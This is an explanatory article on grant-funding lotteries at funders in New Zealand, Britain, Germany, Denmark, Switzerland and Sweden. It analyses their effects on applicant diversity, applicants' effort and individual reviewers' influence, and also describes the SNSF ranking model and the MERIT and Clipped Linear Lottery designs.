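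Winners were also more likely to reply (61 percent) than applicants whom panels had rejected (24 percent), so the overall figures for these years overstate support for the draw. Of the 76 people from 2013 to 2018 who replied, 55 percent accepted the draw for Explorer Grants and 33 percent wanted it used elsewhere. Weighting each group by its true size lowers those figures to about 50 and 28 percent.

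The 2019 applicants are a better guide, because they answered before they heard whether they had won, and 68 percent of them replied. Subtracting the earlier group from the totals shows that 37 of these 50 people, or 74 percent, accepted the draw, and half would have accepted it for other grants. But all of them had chosen to apply to a lottery, and the survey didn't reach researchers who may have stayed away because they disliked the idea. The council sent out the survey itself, which may have encouraged polite answers even though replies were anonymous.

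Three-quarters of applicants said that knowing about the draw made no difference to the time they spent applying, 16 percent said they spent less, and 5 percent said they spent more. The median applicant reported ten days of work. Liu and colleagues think the draw had little effect because applicants still had to convince a panel. The table supports this explanation, since nearly four in five applications failed at the screen and applicants therefore had good reason not to rush.

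### The British Academy's small grants

The British Academy has run a larger test. Its Small Research Grants provide up to £10,000 over a maximum of two years for the direct costs of a project in the humanities or social sciences, such as a pilot study or travel to an archive. Before 2022, the Academy's Fellows, who are senior scholars, reviewed the applications and the best ones won. Now the Fellows decide only whether each application meets a quality threshold, and the Academy draws the winners at random from those that do.

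In *The British Academy is trialling a new, fairer method of selecting its Small Research Grants*, Swain (2022), a vice-president of the Academy, hoped that the draw would save work for assessors and applicants and leave less room for unconscious bias. Swain expected that applicants would no longer need to "check and edit again and again" once an application was good enough. The Academy also began giving applicants some feedback for the first time, a separate improvement that makes the effects of the draw harder to isolate.

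The trial was due to end in 2025, but the British Academy extended it to 2028, according to *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). Since autumn 2024, the Academy has also used a draw for seed grants to early-career researchers. The Academy reports that about 60 percent of applications have passed the screen in each round, though its chief executive, Hetan Shah, put the figure at about 50 percent in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025).

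Applications to the British Academy rose quickly after it introduced a draw. It used to receive about 600 per round. The first two rounds with a draw brought in 1,702 in total, 32 percent more than the year before, according to the Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial show greater diversity* (2023). By early 2025, a single round attracted more than 1,100.

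In 2025 the British Academy made 212 awards from 1,200 applications, a success rate of 18 percent. In the latest results, for 2025–26, it made 244 awards worth over £2.2 million from more than 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19 percent.

Chance plays a much bigger role here than in New Zealand. A success rate of 19 percent with 244 awards implies about 1,280 applications. If 60 percent passed the screen, about 770 entered the draw, each with a 32 percent chance of selection. About 510 applicants failed at the screen and about 530 lost the draw. With Shah's lower pass rate, the chance of selection would be 38 percent, and the draw would still account for about two in five of the failures.

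Shah said that early-career researchers liked being able to tell their universities that they had passed the quality test and lost only in the draw. This is anecdotal, but it counts against the worry that a lottery would embarrass applicants.

However, the growth in applications has lowered the chances of anyone who would have applied under the old system. If the Academy had made the same 244 awards with only 600 applicants, 41 percent of them would have succeeded. The number of applicants has doubled, which has roughly halved the success rate. The drop comes from the scheme's popularity, not from random selection as such.

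### Who applies and who is chosen

The Academy's main claim in support of the draw is that a wider range of people now receive its grants. That could be because more people from under-represented groups apply, or because their applications succeed more often. Only the second would be evidence that the draw had removed a bias from the selection.

| Group | Share of applications, before → after | Share of awards, before → after | Source |
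|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 13% → 19% | 11% → 17% | British Academy |
| Black or Black British | 3% → 4% | 2% → 3% | British Academy |
| All non-white researchers | 25% → 35% | 19% → 34% | Times Higher Education |

The first row shows that before the draw was introduced, Asian and Asian British researchers made up 13 percent of applicants and 11 percent of winners, so their success rate was about 85 percent of the average. If that ratio had stayed the same while their share of applications rose to 19 percent, their share of awards would have risen to about 16 percent. It rose to 17 percent. So about five of the six extra percentage points came from their larger share of applications, and at most one came from a higher success rate relative to the average. Rounding could account for that last point, and so could chance, which would often move a share of this size by a point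 even with 1,000 awards. The numbers for Black researchers are too small for the same calculation.

The figures Shah gave Times Higher Education lead to a different answer. By the same arithmetic, the change in applicants would have raised non-white researchers' share of awards from 19 to about 27 percent, and the selection would have added the other seven points or so. Taken at face value, this means the handicap had nearly disappeared.

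The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. If both are right, non-white researchers who are neither Asian nor Black went from 6 to 14 percent of awards, while their share of applications rose only from 9 to 12 percent. They would have gone from doing worse than average to doing better, which an even-handed draw could cause only by luck. More likely, the two sources cover different rounds or sort people into different categories. The Academy's own figures are later and more detailed, so they deserve more weight, and they give little sign that the selection has changed.

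Knowing each group's share of the pool would help to settle this. Everyone in the pool has the same chance of being drawn, so apart from luck a group's share of the winners should match its share of the pool. If Asian researchers made up 19 percent of applicants but 17 percent of the pool, the Fellows were still screening them out more often than others, but if they made up 19 percent of the pool as well, the gap was bad luck. The Academy's announcement gives figures for applications and awards but not for the pool.

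The evidence on the change in applicants is better. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change…*, measured how much applications to the small grants changed after 2022 and subtracted the change over the same years in two Academy fellowship schemes that did not switch to a draw. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced all three schemes, such as a general rise in demand for research money. After the subtraction, the small grants still had about 500 extra applicants a year, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers.

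The British trial therefore does have a comparison group, at least for applicants. But comparing it with the other schemes doesn't remove the effects of things specific to the small grants, such as the new feedback and the publicity around an unusual experiment. The fellowships also suit people at particular career stages, who may apply for different reasons. And the estimate is smaller than the raw increase suggests. The Academy runs two rounds a year, so 500 more applications in each would be 1,000 a year. The difference may be because Thomas and colleagues used earlier rounds, when the increase was smaller, or because applications to the other schemes rose too.

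Shah told Times Higher Education that this change in the applicants had surprised him. He thought the Academy had sent a signal by doing something radical, which led people who had ruled themselves out to apply. If he is right, announcing the lottery increased diversity more than the draw itself did, and the effect might fade once lotteries are no longer news. Shah also said that more projects that "go against the stream" were winning support, but he gave no numbers.

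The evidence on institutions is weaker. By January 2025, grant holders came from 112 institutions, including some that had rarely or never won before, but any scheme that keeps giving out hundreds of grants will keep adding new institutions. A fairer measure is the share of awards that went to researchers outside Oxford, Cambridge and London or working independently, which rose only from 85 to 87 percent. The small grants were already spread widely before the draw was introduced, so there was little concentration to correct.

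All of these results are indirect evidence for a funder worried about its reviewers' taste. Ethnicity and employer are easy to count, but they bear on prejudice. To learn about taste, the Academy would have to sort applications by method or school of thought and check whether approaches that Fellows used to mark down now win more often.

### Does a draw save effort?

One of the main drawbacks of any grant competition is the time applicants spend on it. Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom made the best-known theoretical case that a lottery would reduce that time, in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2019). In their model, each researcher has an idea of a certain value and decides how much work to put into a proposal. More work makes a proposal better, and better ideas take less work to turn into good proposals. The funder ranks the proposals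 and funds the top few.

A ranking rewards applicants for doing better than others. An applicant who spends an extra week on a proposal may overtake a rival, but if everyone does the same, the number of grants stays the same and everyone has lost a week. Gross and Bergstrom found that when few proposals can win, the effort researchers put into writing them may be worth about as much as all the science the grants make possible. The loss can be even greater when a grant also brings promotion or prestige, because researchers will then work harder for it than the science alone would justify.

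As a simplified example, suppose ten researchers with equally good ideas compete for three awards, and each would give up 60 days of work to be sure of one. With a three-in-ten chance of winning, it is worth spending up to 18 days on a proposal. If anyone spends less, a rival can overtake them with a little more polish, so competition pushes the average towards 18 days. At that average, the ten researchers spend 180 days in total, which equals the entire value of the three awards.

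Now suppose the funder runs a threshold lottery, and five days of work are enough to pass the screen. A sixth day doesn't improve an applicant's chances, so all ten stop at five, and the total falls from 180 days to 50.

In this model, a draw makes the average funded idea somewhat weaker. People with good ideas find it easier to write good proposals, so when ideas differ in value, the funder can learn something about an idea from the effort put into its proposal. A draw discards some of that information. Gross and Bergstrom argued that the time saved could more than make up for this.

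The example also assumes a fixed number of applicants, but the British Academy's experience suggests that it could rise. If the lottery attracts 20 people instead of ten, they spend 100 days applying between them. If it attracts 36, they spend 180 days, and no time is saved. Each then has a one-in-twelve chance of an award worth 60 days. That chance is worth five days, the same as the time it takes to apply, so nobody else has a reason to join. An easier application therefore draws in more people until there are no more eligible researchers or the time saved falls to zero.

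By this reckoning, the Academy's applicants would have to spend about half as long on each application to keep their total hours the same after the number of applications doubled. The head of the Leverhulme Trust, which helps to pay for the grants, said the trial had reduced the burden on reviewers. That may be true of each application, since a yes-or-no decision is quicker than a ranking. But the Fellows have twice as many applications to read, and the Academy's announcements don't include figures for the hours that applicants or Fellows spend.

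The only direct evidence on whether lotteries save applicants time comes from New Zealand, where most applicants spent as long on their proposals as they would have otherwise. This isn't a fair test of Gross and Bergstrom's argument, because the time saving they describe depends on applicants knowing that a sound proposal will pass the screen. When 78 percent fail the screen, applicants still have to compete to pass it, and they can't be sure how good a proposal must be. A British applicant who knows that 60 percent pass has more reason to stop polishing, although one whose proposal is close to the threshold still has good reason to continue.

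Some new applicants have good ideas that the funder would never otherwise have seen, and attracting them was one of the aims of the British trial. But extra applications also take time to write and process, so a funder can't count new applicants as a benefit and also promise that a draw will save everyone time, unless it has measured the time.

### Drawing before the review

A funder can stop extra applicants from creating extra work by holding the draw first. Germany's Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education has done this since 2023 in its Freiraum programme, which pays for new ideas in university teaching. About 280,000 people are eligible. In 2022 the foundation took applications first come, first served. Since then, applicants have sent in a short expression of interest, and a draw has decided who may write a full proposal, according to the Research on Research Institute's *‘Lottery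 First’ methods*. Reviewers then choose the winners from those proposals.

Suppose 1,000 people each spend ten days on a full proposal, for a total of 10,000 days. If they each spend half a day on an expression of interest instead, and the 200 who are drawn then spend ten days each on a proposal, the total falls to 2,500 days. Reviewers read 200 proposals instead of 1,000. Another 500 applicants would add 250 days without adding any reviewing.

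Denmark's Villum Foundation has adopted a similar draw for the same reason. Growing interest in its Villum Experiment programme, which supports unorthodox scientific ideas, had been lowering success rates. In the past two rounds, the foundation fixed the number of full applications in advance and drew lots among the expressions of interest. Reviewers then assess the full applications without knowing who wrote them.

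Finn Luebber, Sören Krach and colleagues (2025) studied the German programme and found that drawing before peer review was associated with a higher share of women and a lower estimated cost. The lower cost is expected from the arithmetic. The higher share of women needs more explanation, because a draw doesn't favour women over men. Apart from luck, their share of those invited to write a full proposal should match their share of those who entered. A lasting rise must therefore come from more women entering, fewer women dropping out before the full proposal, or the reviewers' choices afterwards. A half-day form may plausibly attract people who can't risk spending ten days on an application that will probably fail, such as those with children to look after. The association doesn't prove that the draw caused the rise, and Krach also works with the foundation on designing its lotteries.

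An individual reviewer's power depends heavily on whether the draw comes before or after review. In New Zealand and Britain, where it comes after, a reviewer can help keep a proposal out of the pool but can't choose the winners from within it. In the German scheme, reviewers choose the winners from the proposals that have been drawn. If they dislike a certain approach, they can mark down every such proposal that survives the draw, just as they could under ordinary review. But they can't guarantee a grant to a favourite, because if one in five applicants is drawn, the favourite has a four in five chance of being eliminated before they see it.

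## How does the Swiss funder decide which proposals go into the draw?

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) uses a statistical model to choose which proposals enter the draw. Panel members vote on each proposal separately, and the model estimates where each proposal ranks and how uncertain that rank is. The SNSF then draws lots among proposals whose likely ranks span the funding line. In the six schemes with published figures, about 8 percent of the proposals that panels discussed went into a draw. The model corrects for members who give everyone low marks, but not for a member who gives low marks to only one kind of research.

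### A tie-breaker for panels that were stuck

The SNSF first tried draws in Postdoc.Mobility, a fellowship that sends junior researchers abroad for up to two years. Research Professional News' *‘Unbiased’ approach will be used* dates the trial to 2018–2020, although the first draws may not have taken place until 2019. Marco Bieri, an SNSF officer, told Trentacosti (2021), in *Using lotteries to allocate research funding*, that the SNSF tried draws because panels sometimes had to choose between proposals near the funding line that they could barely separate on the official criteria. He worried that panel members would then fall back on irrelevant criteria or give one criterion too much weight.

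In this early version, a draw took place only if the panel could not reach a decision. Bieri, Roser and colleagues (2021), in *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications*, describe the call of August 2019, which attracted 134 applications. Panels discussed 67 of them and sent eight to a draw, and four of the eight won. The researchers also calculated how many applications would have entered a draw if the SNSF had skipped the meetings and drawn lots whenever the funding line ran through a group with identical average scores. The number was 23 with two reviewers per application and 19 with three. So the panels broke most of these ties by talking, perhaps because members learned something from one another or because somebody argued well.

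Staff write each proposal's number on paper and put it in an opaque capsule. They then take the capsules one by one from a transparent bowl and film the draw. Applicants learn from the decision letter whether lots decided the outcome. Bieri said applicants mostly accepted the draw, while panel members had more doubts at first.

The SNSF made the draw an option in all its schemes in 2021. A year later it merged its review methods into one standard procedure, described in its *Evaluation enhanced and standardised*, and kept the draw as the last step.

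### From the proposal to the vote

At least two outside experts, mostly based abroad, usually review a proposal first. Two members of the panel, called referees, then assess it and each recommend a mark from 1 to 9. If the proposal is clearly weak, the panel can reject it without discussion, though any member can ask to discuss it. The SNSF's *Evaluation procedure* advises panels to discuss at least half of all proposals.

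At the meeting, the referees present the proposal, the panel discusses it, and every member votes electronically. Nobody sees the others' votes until everyone has voted. Members may give any mark, but under SNSF's *Guidelines for reviewers and referees* (2025) the chair can ask for an explanation if a vote is at least three points away from the nearer referee's recommendation and the reasons aren't clear.

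A committee of the Research Council, the body of researchers responsible for the SNSF's funding decisions, sets the funding line using the ranking and the budget, rather than leaving this to the panel. The SNSF's *Rules of Procedure for the Bodies of the Research Council* (2025) require this separation and forbid any criterion that the funding rules don't mention. If the line runs through a group of equally good proposals, the committee can draw lots or fund none of them, but it isn't supposed to pick a favourite.

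### What the model does with the votes

The simplest way to rank the proposals would be by their average vote. But members with a conflict of interest don't vote, so an average can depend on who was out of the room. The model that Heyard and colleagues developed for the SNSF splits each vote into parts:

vote = overall average + proposal effect + voter effect + error

The proposal effect is how much better or worse than average the panel as a whole finds the proposal, which is what the funder wants to know. The voter effect is mainly how strict or generous a panel member is, and the error is whatever remains.

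This is a *hierarchical* model, meaning it uses the votes on all the proposals to estimate each proposal's effect. It assumes that the effects follow a bell curve and estimates the width of that curve from the data. If a proposal has a very high average, some of that is probably luck, so the model moves the proposal's estimate towards the middle, and moves it further when there are fewer votes.

Suppose the proposal effects have a variance of 1, and everything else that affects a single vote has a variance of 4. Averaging ten votes reduces the 4 to 0.4, and the model multiplies the distance between the proposal's average vote and the overall average by 1 ÷ (1 + 0.4). A proposal whose votes average 1.4 points above the overall average gets an estimated effect of 1.0. With only five votes, the estimate would be about 0.8.

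The model estimates each member's strictness in a similar way. Suppose nine members of a panel give both proposals P and Q a 7. The tenth, who usually votes a point below everyone else, gives P a 6 and can't vote on Q because she works with the applicant. P averages 6.9 and Q averages 7.0, so P ranks lower only because she voted on it. The model uses her other votes to estimate how strict she is, and then corrects for most of the difference.

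The full version of the model also lets a member's strictness vary between proposals, for example because the member likes some more than others. But members vote only once on each proposal, so the model can't separate liking from momentary error and treats both as noise.

The last step is to turn the estimates into ranks. A computer generates thousands of sets of proposal effects that are consistent with the votes, and ranks the proposals in each set. A proposal's average position across all these rankings is its *expected rank*. It can also be written as

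expected rank = 1 + the sum of the probabilities that each other proposal is better

If a proposal has two rivals, one with a 20 percent chance of being better than it and the other with a 50 percent chance, its expected rank is 1.7.

The middle half of a proposal's positions is its 50 percent *credible interval*. If the model's assumptions hold, the proposal's true rank has about an even chance of lying in that range. The SNSF places a provisional funding line at the expected rank of the last proposal it can afford. Proposals whose intervals overlap the line are candidates for the draw.

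### A worked example

Suppose six proposals compete for three awards, and the model produces these invented results:

| Proposal | Expected rank | 50% credible interval | Result | Selection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1.5 | 1 to 2 | Funded | 100% |
| V | 2.3 | 2 to 3 | Funded | 100% |
| W | 3.5 | 3 to 4 | Draw | 33% |
| X | 3.8 | 3 to 5 | Draw | 33% |
| Y | 4.3 | 3 to 5 | Draw | 33% |
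| Z | 5.6 | 5 to 6 | Rejected | 0% |

W has the third-best expected rank, so the provisional line is at 3.5. The intervals of U and V end before the line, so both are funded. Z's begins after it, so Z is rejected. The other three intervals include 3.5, so the funder draws lots among W, X and Y for the one remaining award. An ordinary ranking would have given it to W, and a funder that fully trusted the model could do the same.

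With money for only two awards, the line would be at V's expected rank of 2.3. Only V's interval includes 2.3, so U and V would win without a draw. The size of the pool therefore depends on the budget as well as the votes.

Which proposals enter the draw also depends on the use of a 50 percent interval, which Heyard and colleagues call a political choice. Lotteries are controversial, and a narrow interval keeps the pool small. With a 90 percent interval, V might have entered the draw too. But with the narrow interval, a proposal can be rejected without entering the draw even though it has almost a one-in-four chance of truly belonging above the line.

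### Trying the model on real votes

Heyard and colleagues tested the model on the Postdoc.Mobility call of February 2020. The panels discussed 79 of the 181 applications and had 32 awards left for them. The researchers used the model to sort these 79 into proposals to fund, enter in the draw or reject.

| Panel | Applications | Discussed | Awards available | Funded outright | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
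| Humanities | 23 | 11 | 4 | 4 | None |
| Social sciences | 38 | 18 | 7 | 7 | None |
| Biology | 35 | 18 | 8 | 8 | None |
| Medicine | 35 | 14 | 7 | 5 | 4 proposals for 2 awards |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 50 | 18 | 6 | 4 | 4 proposals for 2 awards |

Only two of the five panels needed a draw. Eight proposals, about a tenth of those discussed, would have entered a draw, and chance would have decided four of the 32 awards.

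The second test used 353 proposals for project funding, the SNSF's main type of grant, in mathematics, natural sciences and engineering. Four panels of nine members had each voted on about a quarter of them. To combine the results into one ranking, the researchers added a panel effect to the model, so that a proposal wouldn't rank lower just because it went to a strict panel. This works only if the panels received equally good proposals on average. If one panel happened to get better ones, the model could wrongly attribute their higher scores to the panel's generosity. That risk hardly mattered here, because the estimated variance between panels was 0.01, compared with 1.13 between proposals. The funding line fell at the 106th proposal, and a group of others were too close to it to separate.

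Members agreed much more closely in the second test. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.82 to 0.85 within the project panels and 0.31 to 0.50 within the fellowship panels. Heyard and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the narrower range of quality in the fellowship data. A narrow range also lowered agreement among the NIH's best applications.

Neither test can show whether the model ranks proposals correctly, because nobody knows their true order. Heyard and colleagues therefore simulated 500 rounds in which ten members, one of them especially erratic, voted on 50 proposals of known quality. Ranking by average vote put proposals about 2.1 places from their true position, and the simplest version of the model improved this slightly, to about 1.9.

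### How often the draw decides an award

The fullest record of actual use is *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* (2024), which the SNSF commissioned from the consultancies CultureBase, Different Angles and SIRIS Academic. It covers 55 panels in six schemes since 2022. These panels discussed 3,137 proposals and sent about 250 of them (8 percent) to a draw. About 60 percent of those won, so the draws decided around 150 awards, or 9 percent of all awards in the sample.

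About 6 percent of all applications went into a draw, counting the proposals that panels set aside before discussion in the total. Horizons' *An almost fair system under stress* gives an earlier figure of 4.5 percent for project applications. The SNSF evaluated 8,997 proposals in 2025 and approved 2,849, according to its *Annual report 2025*. If the 6 percent rate still held and applied to every scheme, about 540 proposals would have entered a draw that year.

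Panels differed widely in how often they used a draw. Thirteen of the 55 panels sent nothing to a draw, while two fellowship panels in the humanities and social sciences sent 29 percent of the proposals they discussed. Draws are more common when average votes cluster around the funding line, often because the panel has already set aside the weakest proposals and the remaining ones are similar. Some panel members also blamed the clustering on colleagues who used only the top of the scale, and 55 percent of the votes were a 7, 8 or 9.

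Panel members told the consultancies that the draw decided too much. Several thought it should settle 5 to 10 percent of awards but believed it could be settling 25 to 33 percent. The consultancies called these worries largely unfounded, citing the average of 6 percent of applications that went into a draw. But the members were talking about awards, for which the comparable figure is 9 percent, close to the top of their preferred range. Members of the two panels at 29 percent had good reason to think that draws were common.

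The consultancies also compared the SNSF's decisions with those that a ranking by average vote would have produced. The model almost never turned a clear rejection into a clear award, or the reverse. It mainly enlarged the lottery pool. The model sent 8 percent of discussed proposals to a draw, while only about 1 percent would have tied at the funding line under simple averages. Correcting for strict and generous members therefore seems to have changed few decisions by itself, as we would expect if most members vote on most proposals, since differences in strictness then largely cancel out.

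The SNSF now limits researchers to one project proposal every twelve months, but fundsforNGOs (2026) reports limited exceptions for proposals affected by random selection. People who lose a draw may therefore be able to reapply sooner.

### How much power one voter keeps

A member can't gain much influence by being harsh to everyone, because the model corrects for it, but the model doesn't remove a bias against one type of research. Suppose a panel of ten votes on 100 proposals, and one member takes three points off the 20 that use a method she dislikes. Her average vote falls by 0.6, so the model treats her as a strict voter and raises all her votes by up to 0.6, including those on the 80 proposals she has nothing against. Her bias still lowers her votes on the 20 proposals by three points relative to the other 80, which lowers their panel averages by 0.3 relative to the others.

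A difference of 0.3 is often too small to matter, but about 30 percent of the proposals in the consultancies' sample had an average vote within half a point of the funding line. Her mark can determine whether one of these enters the pool. Some later lottery designs try to make this cutoff less sharp.

The simple version of the model, which Heyard and colleagues recommend, also gives no special treatment to proposals that divide the panel. A proposal that ten members all score 6 and one that five members score 3 and five score 9 both average 6, so they get the same expected rank and the same interval, apart from any corrections for strictness. A more complex version allows disagreement about a proposal to widen its interval, which would make the proposal more likely to enter the draw. The consultancies suggest that divisive proposals already go to a draw more often, but their evidence compares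 whole panels, so it doesn't show whether a single divisive proposal is more likely to enter one.

The secret vote gives members some protection from pressure, but a persuasive member can still sway them during the discussion beforehand, and the model cannot detect this. If everyone moves towards her view, the proposal effect moves too, and the closer agreement can narrow the intervals and shrink the pool. The intervals measure only how much these panel members disagreed. The repeated reviews of the same proposals suggest that a different panel might have reached a different decision.

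Two referees have even more influence over proposals that the panel never discusses. Their recommendations normally decide the outcome unless someone asks for a discussion, and neither the model nor the draw applies to these proposals. In the consultancies' sample, panels set aside 1,246 of 4,383 applications (28 percent) before the discussion. The figure was 65 percent for the humanities and social sciences fellowships.

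## Which kind of draw limits one reviewer's influence most?

The best draw depends on whether the reviewer is trying to sway a single proposal or favours a whole kind of research. If the reviewer consistently favours one kind of research, a threshold lottery with a large pool works best, because no proposal in the pool is sure of an award. A newer design, the Clipped Linear Lottery, is better at limiting how much one reviewer can change a single proposal's chance of funding. Tie-break lotteries limit a reviewer's influence least. A short proof shows that none of these draws can raise the expected quality of the funded work if the funder fully trusts its own estimates.

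### A measure of influence

A person's *influence* is the most they can change any proposal's probability of selection by changing only their own score. It is 0 for someone whose score never matters, and 1 for someone who can turn a certain rejection into a certain award.

A grantmaker who decides alone has an influence of 1. So does a reviewer with a golden ticket, although Wang notes that in the Danish scheme each reviewer can use it for only one proposal per round.

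Now suppose a funder has 20 awards to give in a threshold lottery, and the grantmaker decides only whether a proposal joins 59 others in the pool. Letting it in raises its chance of an award from zero to 20 in 60, so her influence is one-third. She can still veto the proposal, but she can't secure an award for it. Letting it in lowers the chance of each of the other 59 only from 33.9 to 33.3 percent.

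In general, when one reviewer decides whether a proposal enters the draw, that decision changes its chance of an award by the number of awards divided by the number of proposals in the pool. In New Zealand's 2019 round, 24 applications passed the panel and 15 won, so a reviewer with the deciding vote could move an application's chance from zero to 63 percent. In the two years when the council didn't need a draw, the deciding vote could guarantee an award. At the British Academy, a proposal that passes the screen has only about a 32 percent chance of an award.

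The one-third limit holds only while somebody else controls the rest of the pool. If the grantmaker screens every proposal herself, she can let in just 20 and guarantee that they all win. To prevent this, the funder could set a minimum pool size or let a second person add proposals.

### Why outright awards increase influence

The Swedish research council Formas, which funds work on the environment, agriculture and planning, used a draw with an upper and a lower edge to decide on 1,024 applications in April 2026. Formas' *Explore* (2025) reports that the council funded 20 outright, rejected 784, and drew 65 winners from the other 220, which each had a 30 percent chance.

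A reviewer who lifted an application into the lottery raised its chance of funding from 0 to 30 percent. Lifting one from the lottery to an outright award raised its chance from 30 to 100 percent. If Formas had instead put the top 240 applications into a single pool for all 85 awards, each would have had a 35 percent chance, and no reviewer could have changed an application's chance by more than 35 percentage points. The outright awards protected the 20 best applications from bad luck, but they also doubled the largest change one reviewer could make, to 70 points.

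In any draw with outright awards, the jumps in a proposal's chance of funding at the lower and upper edges of the pool add up to 100 percentage points, so one of them must be at least 50. If the pool is narrow, a reviewer may be able to move a proposal all the way across it, from rejection to a certain award. A threshold lottery has only the lower edge, and the funder can make the jump there as small as it likes by letting in more proposals.

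A reviewer can also gain influence by persuading colleagues, which the measure above leaves out because it holds everyone else's scores fixed. Formas tried to reduce this influence by replacing the panel meeting with a draw, while keeping the expert reviews (*Explore puts chance to work*, 2025). Josefin Wangel, who runs the call, said that some reviewers find it easier than others to argue their case, and hoped that random selection would reduce the effect of "bias and power structures". Formas still asks reviewers to reconsider an application when their grades differ greatly, so a lone dissenter may feel some pressure to change their grade.

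Simulations also suggest that small draws do little to correct reviewers' bias. Feliciani, Luo and Shankar (2024), in *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation*, modelled panels whose scores contained random error and a bias towards some applicants. Lotteries that only broke exact ties were hardly better than ordinary peer review at correcting the bias. When some proposals could win without entering the draw, as at Formas, the results depended heavily on how the funder arranged those awards.

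### MERIT

Swiss panels give every proposal in the pool the same chance, even if one of them looks stronger than the rest. In 2025, Goldberg and colleagues proposed a method called MERIT that can give unequal chances. (The name stands for Maximin Efficient Randomized Interval Top-k.)

MERIT starts with an interval for each proposal, from the lowest to the highest quality the funder considers plausible. The funder could use the reviewers' lowest and highest marks, or the intervals from a statistical model like the Swiss one. The funder can tell which of two proposals is better only if one interval lies wholly above the other.

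Here is a small example with invented intervals:

| Proposal | Plausible quality | Chance with one award | Chance with two awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 7 to 9 | 50% | 100% |
| L | 4 to 8 | 50% | 33% |
| M | 3 to 6 | 0% | 33% |
| N | 3 to 5 | 0% | 33% |

Suppose the funder can make two awards. K is certain to be in the top two, since only L could be better. The other place could belong to L, M or N. If the funder picks K and L but the best two are K and M, it has found only one of them. If it funds K and draws lots among the other three, it finds 1.33 of the best two on average, whichever of L, M and N belongs there.

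MERIT chooses the probabilities that make this worst-case number as high as possible:

maximise, over all sets of selection probabilities, the smallest expected number of truly top proposals funded, over all rankings that fit the intervals

A large competition has too many possible rankings to check them all. The program therefore starts with a few simple constraints and finds the best probabilities for them. It then looks for a ranking under which those probabilities do worse than calculated, adds that ranking to the problem and solves the problem again. It repeats this until it can't find another such ranking. Goldberg and colleagues ran the program on 11,520 conference papers in under five minutes on a laptop.

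They also required that the funder never reject a proposal while funding a clearly worse one, which they call *ex post validity*. To meet this rule, the program moves probability from the worse proposal to the better one until the better one is sure to win or the worse one is sure to lose. Threshold lotteries can break the rule. In the earlier ten-proposal example, G could win with 18 marks while A lost with 28.

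Using the lowest and highest marks as the interval gives a proposal some protection from a lone reviewer. If two colleagues mark it 6 and 7, a third reviewer who gives it a 1 lowers the bottom of the interval to 1, but the top stays at 7. Her mark may prevent the proposal from getting a guaranteed award, but it can't make the proposal look clearly worse than a rival unless her colleagues' marks already did. Similarly, if she gave it a 10, the top would rise to 10 but the bottom would stay at 6.

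Under MERIT, adding an award can lower a proposal's chance of funding. In the table, L's chance falls from 50 to 33 percent when the funder finds money for a second award. Goldberg and colleagues proved that no rule can both always achieve the best worst-case result and always avoid this problem. The Swiss procedure has it too. When Goldberg and colleagues reran that procedure on real data from 2020, raising the number of awards from 89 to 90 cut some proposals' chances from 75 to 52 percent.

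Under the Swiss procedure, a tiny change in one score can greatly change several proposals' chances. Suppose ten proposals compete for three awards. Three have an estimated quality of 1 and intervals from 0 to 2, and the other seven have intervals from 0 to just below 1. The funding line is at 1, the estimate of the third-best proposal, so those three win. If one reviewer then lowers a mark slightly, the third proposal's estimate drops just below 1. The funding line drops with it into all ten intervals, so every proposal enters the draw with a 30 percent chance. The reviewer has cut two other proposals' chances from 100 to 30 percent without changing their scores. Goldberg and colleagues call this *maximum instability* and proved that MERIT never swings between those two extremes.

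On the Swiss data, though, MERIT and the Swiss procedure gave almost the same result. Both sent between 3 and 4 percent of proposals to a draw with about a one-in-two chance of selection. They differed much more on one set of conference data, where MERIT's chances ranged from 16 to 83 percent and the Swiss procedure gave every paper in the pool a 20 percent chance.

### The Clipped Linear Lottery

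MERIT can still react sharply when a small change in a mark makes two intervals overlap. In 2026, Goldberg and colleagues therefore proposed a second design that ties each proposal's chance directly to its score:

selection probability = slope × score + constant, cut off at 0 and 1

The funder picks the slope. The constant is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to the number of awards.

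In their example, four proposals compete for two awards, with a slope of 2 and a constant of −0.6. The two middle proposals score 0.4 and 0.7. Suppose the other two score 0.1 and 0.9.

| Score | 2 × score − 0.6 | Selection probability | Probability after the 0.4 rises to 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |

The probabilities in the third column add up to two, the number of awards. If a reviewer raises the second proposal's score to 0.45, the formula gives it a probability of 0.30, and the total becomes 2.1. To bring the total back to two, the constant has to fall to −0.65, which gives the second proposal a probability of 0.25 and the third 0.75. The small rise in score has moved 0.05 of probability from the third proposal to the second, without a sudden jump.

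The same researchers illustrate an ordinary draw with eight proposals and two awards. The best proposal wins outright, and the next two each have a one in two chance of the other award. One extra point brings the fourth-best proposal into the draw. Its chance rises from zero to one in three, and the chances of the other two in the draw fall from one in two to one in three.

A funder can easily draw winners with unequal chances by laying the proposals' probabilities end to end along a line. In the first version of the example, the second proposal covers 0 to 0.2, the third 0.2 to 1, and the fourth 1 to 2. The funder then picks one random number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.5, the proposals at 0.5 and 1.5 win, which are the third and fourth. If it is 0.1, the second and fourth win.

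No funder seems to have done anything like this yet. As of 2024, Feliciani and colleagues knew of no funding lottery that had given proposals in the same pool different chances of winning.

### Smoothness and its cost

Goldberg and colleagues call a rule *L-smooth* if changing one review by an amount δ (delta), on a scale from 0 to 1, changes all the proposals' probabilities by no more than L × δ in total. The total counts gains and losses alike. They proved that when each score is the average of *r* reviews, the Clipped Linear Lottery has

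L = 2 × slope ÷ r

The factor of 2 counts both the probability one proposal gains and the equal amount its rivals lose. A single proposal's probability can therefore change by at most half the total, or slope × δ ÷ r. If a reviewer moves a mark across the whole scale, δ is 1, so she can change a proposal's probability by at most the slope divided by the number of reviewers.

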